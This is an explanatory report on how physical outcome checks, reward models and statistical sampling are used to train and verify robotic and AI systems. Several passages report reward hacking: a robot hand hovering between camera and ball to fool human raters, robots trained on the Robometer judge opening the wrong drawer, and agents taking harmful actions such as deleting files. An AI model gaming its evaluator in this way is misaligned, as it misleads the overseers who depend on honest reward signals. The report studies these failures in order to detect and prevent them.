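Simone Parisi and colleagues introduced a more general model in 2024, the *monitored Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard description of reinforcement learning, in which a system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The monitored version adds a monitor that determines whether the system observes the reward. This may depend on a sensor's battery or on where a human expert is. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the system can press a button to turn monitoring on, but it receives a penalty for doing so. It has to press the button to learn what earns reward, but after that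 it does best to leave monitoring off.

Some rewards can't be observed however much is spent on checks. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that tries to observe every reward it can, then assumes the worst about the rest and avoids the actions that lead to them. This is prudent, but a maintenance system built this way would avoid every repair that nobody could inspect, including good ones. The model also assumes that the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing, so it allows for missing physical checks but not for errors from a camera.

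Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used a *reward model*, a model trained to predict the reward, when the reward was not visible. Their simulated robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant and could give up 0.2 points to see its reward. It soon stopped doing so because the reward model's predictions were good enough. When the researchers monitored only the left half of the room, the robot still watered the plants in the right half properly. They then put cacti in the right half. The robot lost a point for watering a cactus but never saw the penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the other plants.

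The researchers could reduce such mistakes by training 500 reward models and having the robot act on the more pessimistic predictions. In a test with other unfamiliar plants, this cut watering of the kind of plant the robot had watered most to about a fifth of its previous level.

*Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that is penalized for measuring the state of its surroundings but not for receiving rewards. In one task, it heats or cools a sealed container until the contents are the right mixture of ice, water and gas. As it learns how its actions change the state, it relies less on measurements and more on its own estimates, and it performs the task no worse. Its rewards depend on the true state, so a bad estimate loses it points. A system that also estimated its own rewards would lack this protection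 against bad estimates.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied similar ideas to language models. The researchers first trained models to treat their own most common answer to each question as correct. Performance rose and then collapsed, because the models reinforced their own mistakes. Obtaining the true answers to a random selection of questions did not prevent the collapse. Training became much more stable when the researchers obtained answers to 20 percent of the questions, chosen by predicting where the true answer would change the rewards most.

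Physical tasks may benefit less, because opening a box scores only one attempt, whereas a single correct answer can be used to score all of a model's attempts at a question.

Other recent work concerns checks made outside the system's own training. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains an AI judge to decide whether to investigate further before giving its verdict. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) works out when a finished system should verify an answer and when it should generate more candidates.

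### What each substitute leaves unrewarded

Developers can also change what earns the reward. For the packing robots, the main choices are these:

| What training rewards | Physical checks needed | What goes unrewarded |
|---|---|---|
| A small number of real outcomes | One per attempt | Skills that few of the attempts require, such as packing rare items |
| Outcomes in a simulator | Some, to test the simulator | Coping with anything the simulator leaves out, such as a bag that sticks to the gripper |
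| A reward model's score | Some, to train and test the model | Differences the model can't detect, such as two sizes in identical wrapping |
| Imitation of human packers | Some, to confirm that their boxes are right | Better methods than theirs, and recovery from mistakes they never make |
| Intermediate steps, such as gripping an item | None, if sensors register the steps | Completing the whole order correctly |
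| Following rules along the way | None, if sensors or logs reveal violations | Packing the right items |

These choices work best in combination. Rad and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs, so a robot that never packs an order correctly learns nothing when its boxes are opened and checked. Training it first to copy human packers can get it started. If that raises its success rate from 2 to 30 percent, the share of wasted groups of eight falls from 85 to 6 percent, and the physical checks that follow become far more informative.

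Li and Shi argue for penalising bad actions during a task. They consider agents that make phone calls for people, for instance to settle a billing dispute. A program can easily check whether an agent called outside business hours, but not whether a conversation brought a refund closer. The outcome reward doesn't discourage calls outside business hours, and may even encourage them if they get results.

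The method keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a fixed set of rules that a program applies to every action. An action that breaks a rule gets a penalty, and one that does what a rule requires gets a small credit. Some attempts in a group usually break a rule and others don't, so the system can learn from the difference even when all the attempts fail.

The test used TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Agents trained only on outcomes took an average of 3.71 harmful actions per attempt, such as deleting files, compared with 0.66 for agents also trained with penalties. Their success rates were 12.2 and 9.7 percent respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

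Penalties can also backfire, because a system that does nothing breaks no rules. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept the penalties, success fell to zero in every run. They call this the inaction trap and give four rules for designing penalties:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can recognise, never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the outcome as the main reward.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the right action.
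4. Make sure that the system sometimes takes the right action early in training, if necessary by showing it examples, and that it can't cheat the rule. A trained AI judge of compliance is a poor choice, because the system can learn to fool it.

The results come from stand-in tasks, not live phone calls, and Li works at Pine AI, which deploys such agents. The agents in the TerminalBench test also rarely succeeded, so it is unclear whether penalties would hold back a more capable one. Penalties do not replace physical checks, because a packing robot could learn never to enter an aisle while a person is there and still pack the wrong shirt.

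Rewarding partial progress can reduce the number of outcomes needed for training, but only if some attempts get further than others. In theorem proving, where a computer can count the remaining steps, Li and Shi found that a small model rewarded for progress reached 90 percent success after 4.4 rounds on average, compared with 7.0 when only finished proofs were rewarded. In software repair, no attempt made measurable progress, so the progress reward was always zero and made no difference. A developer can check for this problem by running a few attempts before training starts. Progress in physical work is often harder to confirm than a step in a proof. For example, a gripper sensor can detect that a robot is holding something, but not whether it is the right shirt.

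### Late results and the pull towards cheap checks

Delay can rule out training even when money is no obstacle. Each round starts with the system that the previous round produced, so if every result takes a week, a run of 40 rounds takes at least 40 weeks, even if the developer carries out all 126 attempts in a round at the same time. Fewer and larger rounds would save time but allow fewer adjustments. The stopping rule of Krueger and colleagues doesn't solve this, because it assumes that rewards arrive immediately.

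Late results are also hard to trace to a cause. If a repaired pipe leaks after two winters, the repair may have been poor or the ground may have moved, and the system may have repaired hundreds of other pipes by then. Zitnik and colleagues propose that AI systems in biomedical research keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. A water company could similarly record the method and materials of every repair. It could also reward the system when a repair passes a pressure test the next day, but that test is a proxy, because a joint can pass it and still fail two years later.

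These costs push developers towards tasks that are cheap to check. Suppose a company trains one model for both packing and laboratory work and has $10,000 to spend on checks. It can pay to have 5,000 boxes opened and inspected at $2 each, or for 20 laboratory tests at $500 each. If it spends the money wherever scores rise fastest, most will go to checking boxes, and the model's average score can rise while its laboratory work hardly improves.

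Research on expensive feedback is also biased toward tasks that are easy to check. In the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, most of the tasks were mathematical. Egashira and colleagues chose arithmetic because they needed a perfect check to compare with the flawed ones. Li and Shi wanted to improve agents that make phone calls, but they used software tasks and mathematical proofs because large, repeated experiments on live calls would have been impractical.

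## Using a camera-based judge of robot success in place of the physical outcome

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgments. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. In a task that required grasping a ball, the robot hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp from that angle, and the people watching approved. The researchers then drew thick lines in the scene to help viewers judge depth, which solved that problem.

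The reward model had correctly learned what people approved of, but those people were judging only how the robot's behavior looked on camera. A touch sensor on the ball would have given a different result. Many robot laboratories now use models to score the video without a person watching, so it matters even more whether a task that looks successful on video has physically succeeded.

### How a visual reward model scores an attempt

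A visual reward model takes camera frames and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and returns a number for how well the robot carried it out. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, describe a recent example that anyone can download. It works in three steps:

1. Software picks eight frames spread over the attempt.
2. A vision-language model, a neural network already trained on large amounts of images and text, processes the frames together with the instruction.
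3. For each frame, small added networks output two numbers between 0 and 1: the progress so far and the probability that the task is complete.

Labeling successful demonstrations takes almost no work, because a frame halfway through gets a progress target of 0.5 and the last frame gets 1. This doesn't work for failures, because a robot that drops a cup halfway hasn't made any definite amount of progress. Liang and colleagues therefore also trained the model to pick the better of two videos. The worse video could be a real failure, a success played partly backwards, or a success at some other task. The training set contained over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people.

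A camera-based judge appeals to laboratories because they can't read off exactly how far a real drawer is open, as they can in a simulator. Without the judge, somebody would have to fit sensors to every drawer, bowl and jar, or watch every attempt. In one of Liang and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm practised taking a bowl out of a dish rack and putting it on the table. Robometer scored the attempts and decided when each one was finished, so people only had to put the bowl back. The arm's success rate, measured over 20 trials, rose from 20 to 85 percent within 45 minutes.

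### A robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

The CriticHack study by Luo and colleagues examined what else a robot learns from such scores. The robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer had moved out by more than another 20 mm.

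The researchers started with a *policy*, the part of a robot's software that chooses its movements. This policy had learned from demonstrations and was still poor at the task. They trained copies of it in simulation, with 5,040 attempts per run. Some copies trained on Robometer's score, and others on the score from RoboReward-8B, an earlier model that grades attempts from 1 to 5. A comparison group trained on the true outcome, the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Luo and colleagues later ran most of the policies on a real robot arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

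| Reward used in training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames (explained below) | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

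In simulation, training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.9. Training on the true outcome raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.6, a rise that could be chance. All five Robometer runs showed the effect, as did three more on a second machine.

The robot had become better at opening drawers but no better at choosing between them. Before training, 55 percent of the attempts in these two categories opened the right drawer. After training on Robometer, 52 percent did, compared with 66 percent after training on the true outcome.

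On the real robot, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. Their wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than that of the policies trained on the true outcome (95 percent interval about 4 to 25 points). The increase in success from 10.8 to 17.5 percent was small enough to be due to chance.

### Why both usual checks passed

Before trusting a reward model, developers usually check that it separates successes from failures, and that success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

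The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. But of the 424 failures, only 72 were wrong-drawer openings. Most of the other 352 had made little progress and were easy to recognise. Against those, the AUROC was 0.914, and against wrong-drawer openings it was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

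(352 ÷ 424) × 0.914 + (72 ÷ 424) × 0.539 = 0.850

A developer who saw only the 0.850 would have no reason to suspect a problem with the drawers. Success also rose, as it should, because Robometer also gave real successes high scores.

Luo and colleagues then rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores dropped almost to zero, so the instruction did affect them. With "open the top drawer", the attempts that had opened the top drawer should have scored highest, but they averaged 0.60, while those that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75. Robometer's score depended on the kind of task and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named.

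### Predicting which failures will grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a rule: training makes an outcome more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it competes with. The rule follows from the way developers commonly limit training, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. Under that penalty, the best new policy changes the probability of each possible attempt like this:

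new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

When β is large, meaning the penalty is strong, the relative growth in an outcome's frequency is proportional to its average score minus the average over all attempts. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer openings and 0.32 overall. The differences are 0.32 and 0.29, so both outcomes should grow at nearly the same rate, while attempts that made no progress become rarer. Wrong-drawer openings should therefore become more common even though Robometer scored them slightly lower than successes.

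The researchers also reweighted the starting policy's attempts with this formula, choosing β to match the increase in score from training. The formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer openings. Training actually raised them by 10.0 and 10.2 points, averaged over eight runs. The formula correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the rise in wrong-drawer openings, perhaps because reweighting only changes the mix of existing behaviour, while training also produces new behaviour.

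With a weaker penalty, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a more restricted version of the drawer task, training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random input to the policy. One run raised wrong-drawer openings from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer would notice that drop in successes, but the milder damage in the main experiment is easier to miss because successes rise.

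Working out which attempts compete takes some knowledge of the robot. In another task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a wooden block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy was usually the alternative to stacking the right cube. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted, before training, that wrong stacks would become more common only if the decoy stood in that position. When it did, they rose from 20 to 69 percent. In the two other arrangements tested, they fell from 18 percent to zero. Comparing wrong stacks with all attempts would have wrongly predicted an increase in one of these two arrangements, where wrong stacks had an average score of 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all attempts and 0.73 for right stacks.

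This gives developers a test to run before training. They collect one set of attempts from the starting policy, label each attempt by its outcome, score the attempts with the reward model and compare the average scores. In the study this took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The test's predictions were correct in all nine cases, and the researchers had made seven of them before training. The test would also have worked on the real robot, where the starting policy's wrong-drawer openings had an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all its attempts.

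Luo and colleagues suggest that when no simulator can supply the labels, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. That should be fine for drawers. For a task like grasping a ball, the 2017 case is a reason to check the object itself, because the person and the reward model would both rely on the same camera.

### The re-rendering repair and its limits

A wrong-drawer opening scores well because a drawer visibly moves, so Luo and colleagues removed that movement from the frames. After each simulated attempt, their software returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, left the robot and the middle drawer as they were, and re-rendered the frames for Robometer to score. The average score of wrong-drawer openings fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Policies trained on these scores did about as well as those trained on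 the true outcome. In the cube arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69 percent, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 percent.

The researchers tried a simpler fix, withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. But the robot had also nudged another drawer that far in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, and training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

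A simulator that can reset the upper drawer also tracks how far the middle one is open, so for one drawer the developer could reward that directly. Re-rendering saves work when there are hundreds of tasks and nobody wants to write an exact success test for each. Re-rendering could fail when the robot has to move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a lid that covers the pot.

The study covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and only the drawer task on a real robot. Its starting policies failed most of the time, which left many low-scoring attempts for training to turn into higher-scoring ones. If a policy already succeeded 90 percent of the time and the scores stayed the same, the average score would be about as high as the score for opening the wrong drawer. By the study's own rule, wrong-drawer openings would then hardly increase, so weak policies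 may be the most at risk. The test before training also covers only the kinds of failure that somebody has labeled.

### False passes from other reward models

Robometer was an attempt to reduce false passes. In the bowl experiment, Liang and colleagues compared it with RoboReward-4B, a smaller version of the model in the drawer study. RoboReward recorded 51 successes, 45 of them false. It often gave the top grade when the arm had picked up something other than the bowl, which ended the attempt and rewarded the mistake. Robometer recorded 18 successes, all real. The robot trained with RoboReward reached 55 percent success, while the one trained with Robometer reached 85 percent.

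In a longer task, the arm had to put a corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward often marked attempts as successful when the corn had landed next to the pot. The robot trained on RoboReward stayed at 20 percent success, while the one trained on Robometer reached 70 percent.

There were no false passes in the bowl experiment, but the judge's accuracy in the drawer study was close to chance. The most likely explanation is that a bowl looks different from the other things on a table, while two drawers in the same cabinet look almost the same. The bowl experiment's eighteen successes are also too few to show that false passes are rare.

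Robometer did worse in Liang and colleagues' own test of failure detection, which used 100 videos of a real arm. Averaged over seven tasks, it caught 77 percent of failures and accepted 70 percent of successes. Its false-pass rate was therefore 0.23 and its false-fail rate 0.30, and 1 − 0.23 − 0.30 = 0.47. If the errors were random, training would need about 4.5 times as many attempts as with a perfect check. For folding a towel, Robometer caught 54 percent of failures and accepted 56 percent of successes, so under the same assumption training would need about 100 times as many attempts. There were only a handful of videos per task, but the results suggest that one reward model can be useful for some tasks and nearly useless for others.

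Some failures don't show in the picture. For example, a jar with a loose lid looks closed until somebody picks it up by the lid. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or how secure a grasp is, so it can miss problems with either until they become visible.

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores movement instead of how finished the scene looks, to make false passes harder to earn. Its model learns from successful demonstrations how the picture should change over the next half second, then compares the direction and size of the predicted change with those of the real one. A robot that stalls just short of the goal may get a high progress score, but it scores poorly here because the picture barely changes.

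The researchers compared Dream2Reward with Robo-Dopamine, a reward model that estimates progress, on a simulated task of closing a microwave door. With Robo-Dopamine, the score climbed while the robot kept failing. The highest-scoring fifth of saved policies had an average true success rate of 0.5 percent, compared with 100 percent with Dream2Reward. The researchers didn't rerun Robometer in this test, but they used it on four real-robot tasks. Policies that used Dream2Reward's scores succeeded in 34.5 percent of 200 trials, compared with 28 percent for Robometer's and 17 percent without a reward model.

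Their evidence on failure detection is weaker. On 400 real-robot recordings, Dream2Reward had an AUROC of 0.95 and Robometer 0.93. But 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, and all 166 failures came from the robot's own policy, so a model could do well partly by telling human-guided movement from the robot's own. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test whether training on their score makes a robot more likely to pick the wrong one of two similar objects.

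### Successes that the robot records itself

Some laboratories use the robot's own sensors to decide whether an attempt succeeded, and then train on the attempts marked as successes. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied this in a simulation of a two-armed robot that either passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted and turned the objects and varied the friction so that some attempts failed. For each task, Bedi then kept 500 attempts that a simple check based on the joint sensors had marked as successes. Of these, 47.6 percent of the cube attempts and 31.8 percent of the peg attempts had failed. The figures depend on how much Bedi disturbed the objects and how crude the check was, so they are not estimates of how often real laboratories make this mistake.

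Bedi then trained two detectors to find the false successes. One used the speeds of the arm's joints during the attempt. The other used only the object's two position coordinates and apparent size in the final camera image. For the cube, the joint detector caught 97 percent of the false successes and the camera detector 99 percent. For the peg, the joint detector caught 65 percent and the camera detector 94 percent. The joint detector also rejected 19 percent of the real insertions, compared with 1 percent for the camera detector.

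Bedi points out that even the 65 percent is probably too high for a real robot. The simulation had no sensor noise, and some of the speed differences between real and false successes were about one part in a thousand, too small for real sensors to pick up reliably. The scripted controller also steered towards the peg's true position, so its movements carried information that a learned policy's might not. The cube failures were easy to detect because they changed the weight on the arm. The study covers two tasks with a single random seed. The camera may also have had an advantage, since it could find the object by colour in a clean simulated image.

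The camera-based judge does much better here than in the drawer study, probably because Bedi's detector learned from the true outcomes of the task it was judging. Luo and colleagues also used true outcomes, training a small classifier on 384 labeled drawer attempts and multiplying its output by Robometer's score. When they started from a different policy, training on the combined score raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-drawer openings. Training on Robometer's score alone raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer openings by 3.8. So a few hundred physical checks of the actual task may improve a camera-based judge more than a million videos of other tasks.

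### Whether video world models notice failures

A *video world model* predicts what a camera would record if a robot carried out a given series of movements. Some of these models also predict how likely the attempt is to succeed. A developer could then judge a plan before the robot moves, but only if the model predicts failure for plans that would fail.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested this by altering successful demonstrations, such as by loosening the grip or letting go too early, and carrying out the altered movements to see what happened. One model gave a success value above 0.5 to about 80 percent of 484 simulated attempts that had actually failed. Its AUROC was 0.495, so it was no better than chance at telling these failures from successes. One possible reason is that training data usually contain only one action for each situation, so a model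 can fit the data perfectly without learning what a different action would have led to.

The researchers repaired the model by training it further on altered demonstrations, including both failures and successes. The share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell to 30 percent (38 percent on average over four repaired models), and the AUROC rose to 0.743. The repaired model also rejected 38 percent of real successes, up from 31 percent.

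The false-pass rate alone can be very misleading here. On a group of longer tasks, the repaired model passed only 2.5 percent of failures, but it also rejected 99 percent of successes.

On a real arm that moved a cup, Xu and colleagues measured whether each predicted video was closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure. For 30 failing attempts, a model trained only on successes produced 27 videos that were closer to success, while the repaired models produced 10. Three people rated some of the videos without knowing which model had made them. They agreed that the repair helped, but saw fewer apparent successes than the automatic measure did, both before and after the repair. The repair still required physical work, because its training data included 90 failures and 24 altered successes that the arm had performed. Better predictions didn't reliably make the robots better at their tasks,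 and one version of the repair made them worse on two simulated household tasks.

### What a team should do before trusting a camera-based judge

The test from the drawer study is cheap enough for most laboratories. At two minutes per attempt, 120 attempts on a real robot take four hours, compared with a week for a full training run. A team could proceed as follows:

1. List the ways in which an attempt could look almost right, such as the wrong drawer, corn beside the pot or a loose lid. Do this before looking at any scores.
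2. Run the starting policy, physically check every attempt and record which kind of failure occurred. If an important kind is too rare to judge, have a person guide the robot through some examples.
3. Compare the average score for each kind of failure with the average for the attempts it could replace. If the failure scores higher, change the reward before training.
4. Score the same videos with an instruction that names a different object. The ranking should reverse, and if it doesn't, the model can't be trusted to tell the two objects apart.
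5. Stage some pairs of attempts that look the same but have different outcomes. If the model can't separate them, add a second camera angle or a sensor that measures the missing quantity, such as the force needed to lift the lid.
6. Measure both false passes and false fails, separately for each task the judge will be used on.
7. During training, physically check some new attempts and count each kind of failure, as well as the successes. On the drawer task, this count would have revealed the problem while the success rate was still rising.
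8. Test the trained policy on the real robot and repeat the comparison of scores, because training may have produced failures that the starting policy never made.

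## How many physical checks are enough

Opening a few random orders a day gives a warehouse some idea of how well its robots pack, but a customer may want a definite claim, such as "fewer than one order in 100 is wrong". Suppose a robot gets a share p of its orders wrong. A randomly chosen order is then right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. If this probability is small, a robot that bad would rarely produce a clean sample. Setting it equal to β, the risk that the warehouse will tolerate, and solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

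n = ln(β) ÷ ln(1 − p)

People usually set β to 5 percent and call this 95 percent confidence. For an error rate of 1 percent the formula gives 298.1, so the warehouse has to open 299 orders and find no mistakes. For 0.1 percent it has to open 2,995. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives a shortcut, which is to divide 3 by the error rate. This gives 300 and 3,000. The table uses the earlier prices of $2 to open an order and $500 for a laboratory test.

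| Claim about the error rate | Clean checks needed | Cost at $2 each | Cost at $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | $118 | $29,500 |
| Below 1% | 299 | $598 | $149,500 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | $5,990 | $1,497,500 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | $59,912 | $14,978,000 |

The warehouse can afford enough checks to support strong claims, while a laboratory may have to settle for the claim in the top row. But paying for the checks won't give the warehouse a sample free of mistakes. Its present robots pack 5 percent of orders wrongly, so 299 random orders would contain about 15 mistakes. If the warehouse opened only orders that the camera had passed, the results would support a claim about only those orders.

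"95 percent confidence" means that a robot with an error rate of 1 percent would have had only a 5 percent chance of passing. This is different from a 95 percent chance that the claim is true. Suppose a company tests 1,000 robots, of which 10 are perfect and 990 get 1 percent of orders wrong. About 49 of the faulty robots will pass along with the 10 perfect ones, so most robots that pass will be faulty.

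A manager can also spoil the test by starting a new count after every mistake, because any robot will pack 299 orders in a row correctly if it gets enough attempts. A manager who wants to allow for a mistake has to decide that before the count starts and open more orders. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent takes 473 checks if one mistake is allowed, or 628 if two are.

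### Checking a fixed batch

The zero-failure rule is about how a robot performs in general. If the warehouse only wants to know about the 10,000 orders it packed today, it can use a formula from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that verify that countries haven't diverted nuclear material. Let N be the number of items in the batch and d the number of bad ones. Each bad item has a chance of n/N of landing in the sample, so all d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β gives

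n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 100 wrong orders among 10,000, the warehouse has to open about 295. If only 10 are wrong, it has to open about 2,589, and if only one is wrong, 9,500. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, criticise the approximation used to calculate these figures for making samples too large. But Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation saves at most three items in any case that matters for safeguards.

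A manual from the IAEA, the international agency that carries out these inspections, bases d on the harm that inspectors want to prevent. In one example, a plant has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. That is the content of 75 containers, so they check 470 of the 12,000. Warehouse staff could similarly ask how many wrong boxes of heart medicine they could tolerate. If the answer is none, they have to open nearly every box.

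The number of checks needed depends little on the size of the batch, unless the batch is small. If 1 percent of items are bad, an inspector who wants a 95 percent chance of catching at least one has to check about 295 items in a batch of 10,000 and about 299 in a batch of a million. In a batch of 200, which would have two bad items, the inspector has to check about 155.

Small batches cause another problem when the check destroys the item. Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025), in *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive*, examined an international standard for sampling single batches. For a batch of 90 and a limit of 2 percent defective, the standard's plan is to test 50 items and accept the batch if all are good. If the items are airbags, testing fires 50 and the customer gets the other 40, where a single defect is 2.5 percent and exceeds the limit. Assuming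 every number of defects was equally likely before testing, Bernburg and Klauenberg put the risk that the remaining items exceed the limit at 44 percent, even when all 50 tested items are good.

### Acceptance sampling and its two risks

The zero-failure rule protects the customer but can reject good robots. A robot with an error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would fail the 299-order test 78 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, a robot could make no more than about one mistake in 5,800 orders.

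Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories from the 1920s, developed a way to balance these interests. In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector checks a sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the number of bad items in the sample doesn't exceed a set limit. The *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a bad batch, and the *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a good one. The parties agree on what counts as a good or bad batch and how much risk each will bear, then choose the sample size and limit accordingly.

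Suppose the warehouse calls a day's orders good if 1 percent are wrong and bad if 5 percent are wrong. It accepts a 5 percent chance of rejecting a good day's orders (the producer's risk) and a 10 percent chance of accepting a bad day's orders (the consumer's risk). The smallest plan that meets both conditions requires opening 132 orders, for $264, and accepting the day's work if three or fewer are wrong. On days with an error rate of 3 percent, the plan is nearly as likely to accept the orders (about 44 percent of the time) as to reject them.

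Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors would check every item in a rejected batch. That would be a waste here, because 5 percent is below the break-even rate of 6.7 percent from Deming's rule. After a rejection, the warehouse would do better to find out what is wrong with the robots.

Repeated sampling reveals more than a single batch can. The international standard for a continuing series of batches is ISO 2859-1, whose current edition is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Inspectors start with normal inspection and then adjust it to the record. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarises when to change:

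- from normal to tightened inspection, when two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail
- from tightened back to normal, when five batches in a row pass
- from normal to reduced, when a score that grows with each good batch reaches 30
- from reduced back to normal, when one batch fails
- from tightened inspection to a complete stop, when five batches fail

If the warehouse applied the tightening rule to its 132-order plan, an error rate of 3 percent would have an 88 percent chance of triggering tightened inspection within five days. An error rate of 1 percent would have about a 2 percent chance. The 2026 edition also lets inspectors skip randomly chosen batches from a producer with a consistently good record.

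ISO's 1999 edition describes rejection as a form of "economic and psychological pressure" on suppliers to maintain quality. This pressure has no effect on a packing robot, but it might affect the company that supplies the robot if the contract made that company pay for rejected batches.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

An inspector who finds that the first five orders are all wrong would learn little by opening another 127. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a *sequential test*, in which the inspector decides after every check whether to accept, reject or continue.

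The inspector keeps a running ratio of how probable the results so far would be with a bad robot to how probable they would be with a good one. With the warehouse's error rates of 5 and 1 percent, the test works like this:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After a wrong order, multiply it by 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5.
3. After a correct order, multiply it by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96.
4. Reject if the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10) ÷ 0.05 = 18, and accept if it falls to 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 0.105. These limits come from the two risks.

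A robot that makes no mistakes passes after 55 checks, and each mistake adds 39 checks before it can pass. It fails if it gets two of the first nine orders wrong. On average, the test takes about 85 checks if the error rate is 1 percent and about 71 if it is 5 percent, compared with 132 under the fixed plan. In a laboratory that pays $500 per test, checking a system with a 1 percent error rate would cost about $42,500 on average instead of $66,000. A single run can take longer than the fixed plan, especially when the error rate is between 1 and 5 percent, so the inspector may want to set a maximum number of checks.

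Wald's limits allow for looking at the results after every check. A fixed plan doesn't, so an inspector who follows one but stops whenever the results look good will accept too many bad robots.

Sequential testing needs fewer checks but can take longer. If each result takes a week, running 85 checks one after another takes more than a year and a half. A laboratory with enough equipment could run all 132 at once. Two-stage plans, such as those in an ISO standard (2022), are a compromise. The inspector checks a small sample first and takes a second only if the result is unclear, with both sample sizes chosen to keep the expected number of checks low.

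### When 299 checks are worth fewer

All these calculations assume that each check adds independent information. Checks from the same place often don't. If one warehouse has a badly lit shelf, its robots may repeat the same mistake all day, while the robots at another warehouse never make it. A common correction divides the number of checks by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of checks per site and ρ is the correlation between two checks at the same site. A correlation of 0 means that they are no more alike than checks from different sites, and 1 means that all checks at a site give the same result. With 50 checks per site and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so 299 checks are worth about 51. A clean result then supports an error rate below about 6 percent instead of 1 percent.

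The remedy is to visit more sites, but that adds travel costs. Suppose it costs $1,000 to send an inspector to a site and $20 for each check there. With 50 checks per site, the company needs 1,765 checks at 36 sites to match 299 independent checks, and it pays about $71,000. One check at each of 299 sites would cost about $305,000. The cheapest arrangement is about 21 checks at each of 43 sites, for about $61,000.

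If no check finds a mistake, the company can't tell from the sample whether mistakes would come in clusters. It has to estimate the correlation from earlier failures or assume a cautious figure.

The 299 clean checks are evidence about the version of the AI model that packed those orders. After an update, the count restarts at zero unless somebody assumes that both versions behave alike. The 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1 treats different production processes separately, and a new model that changes how the robot packs is arguably a new process. Repeating the 299 checks after every monthly update would cost a warehouse $7,176 a year and a laboratory nearly $1.8 million.

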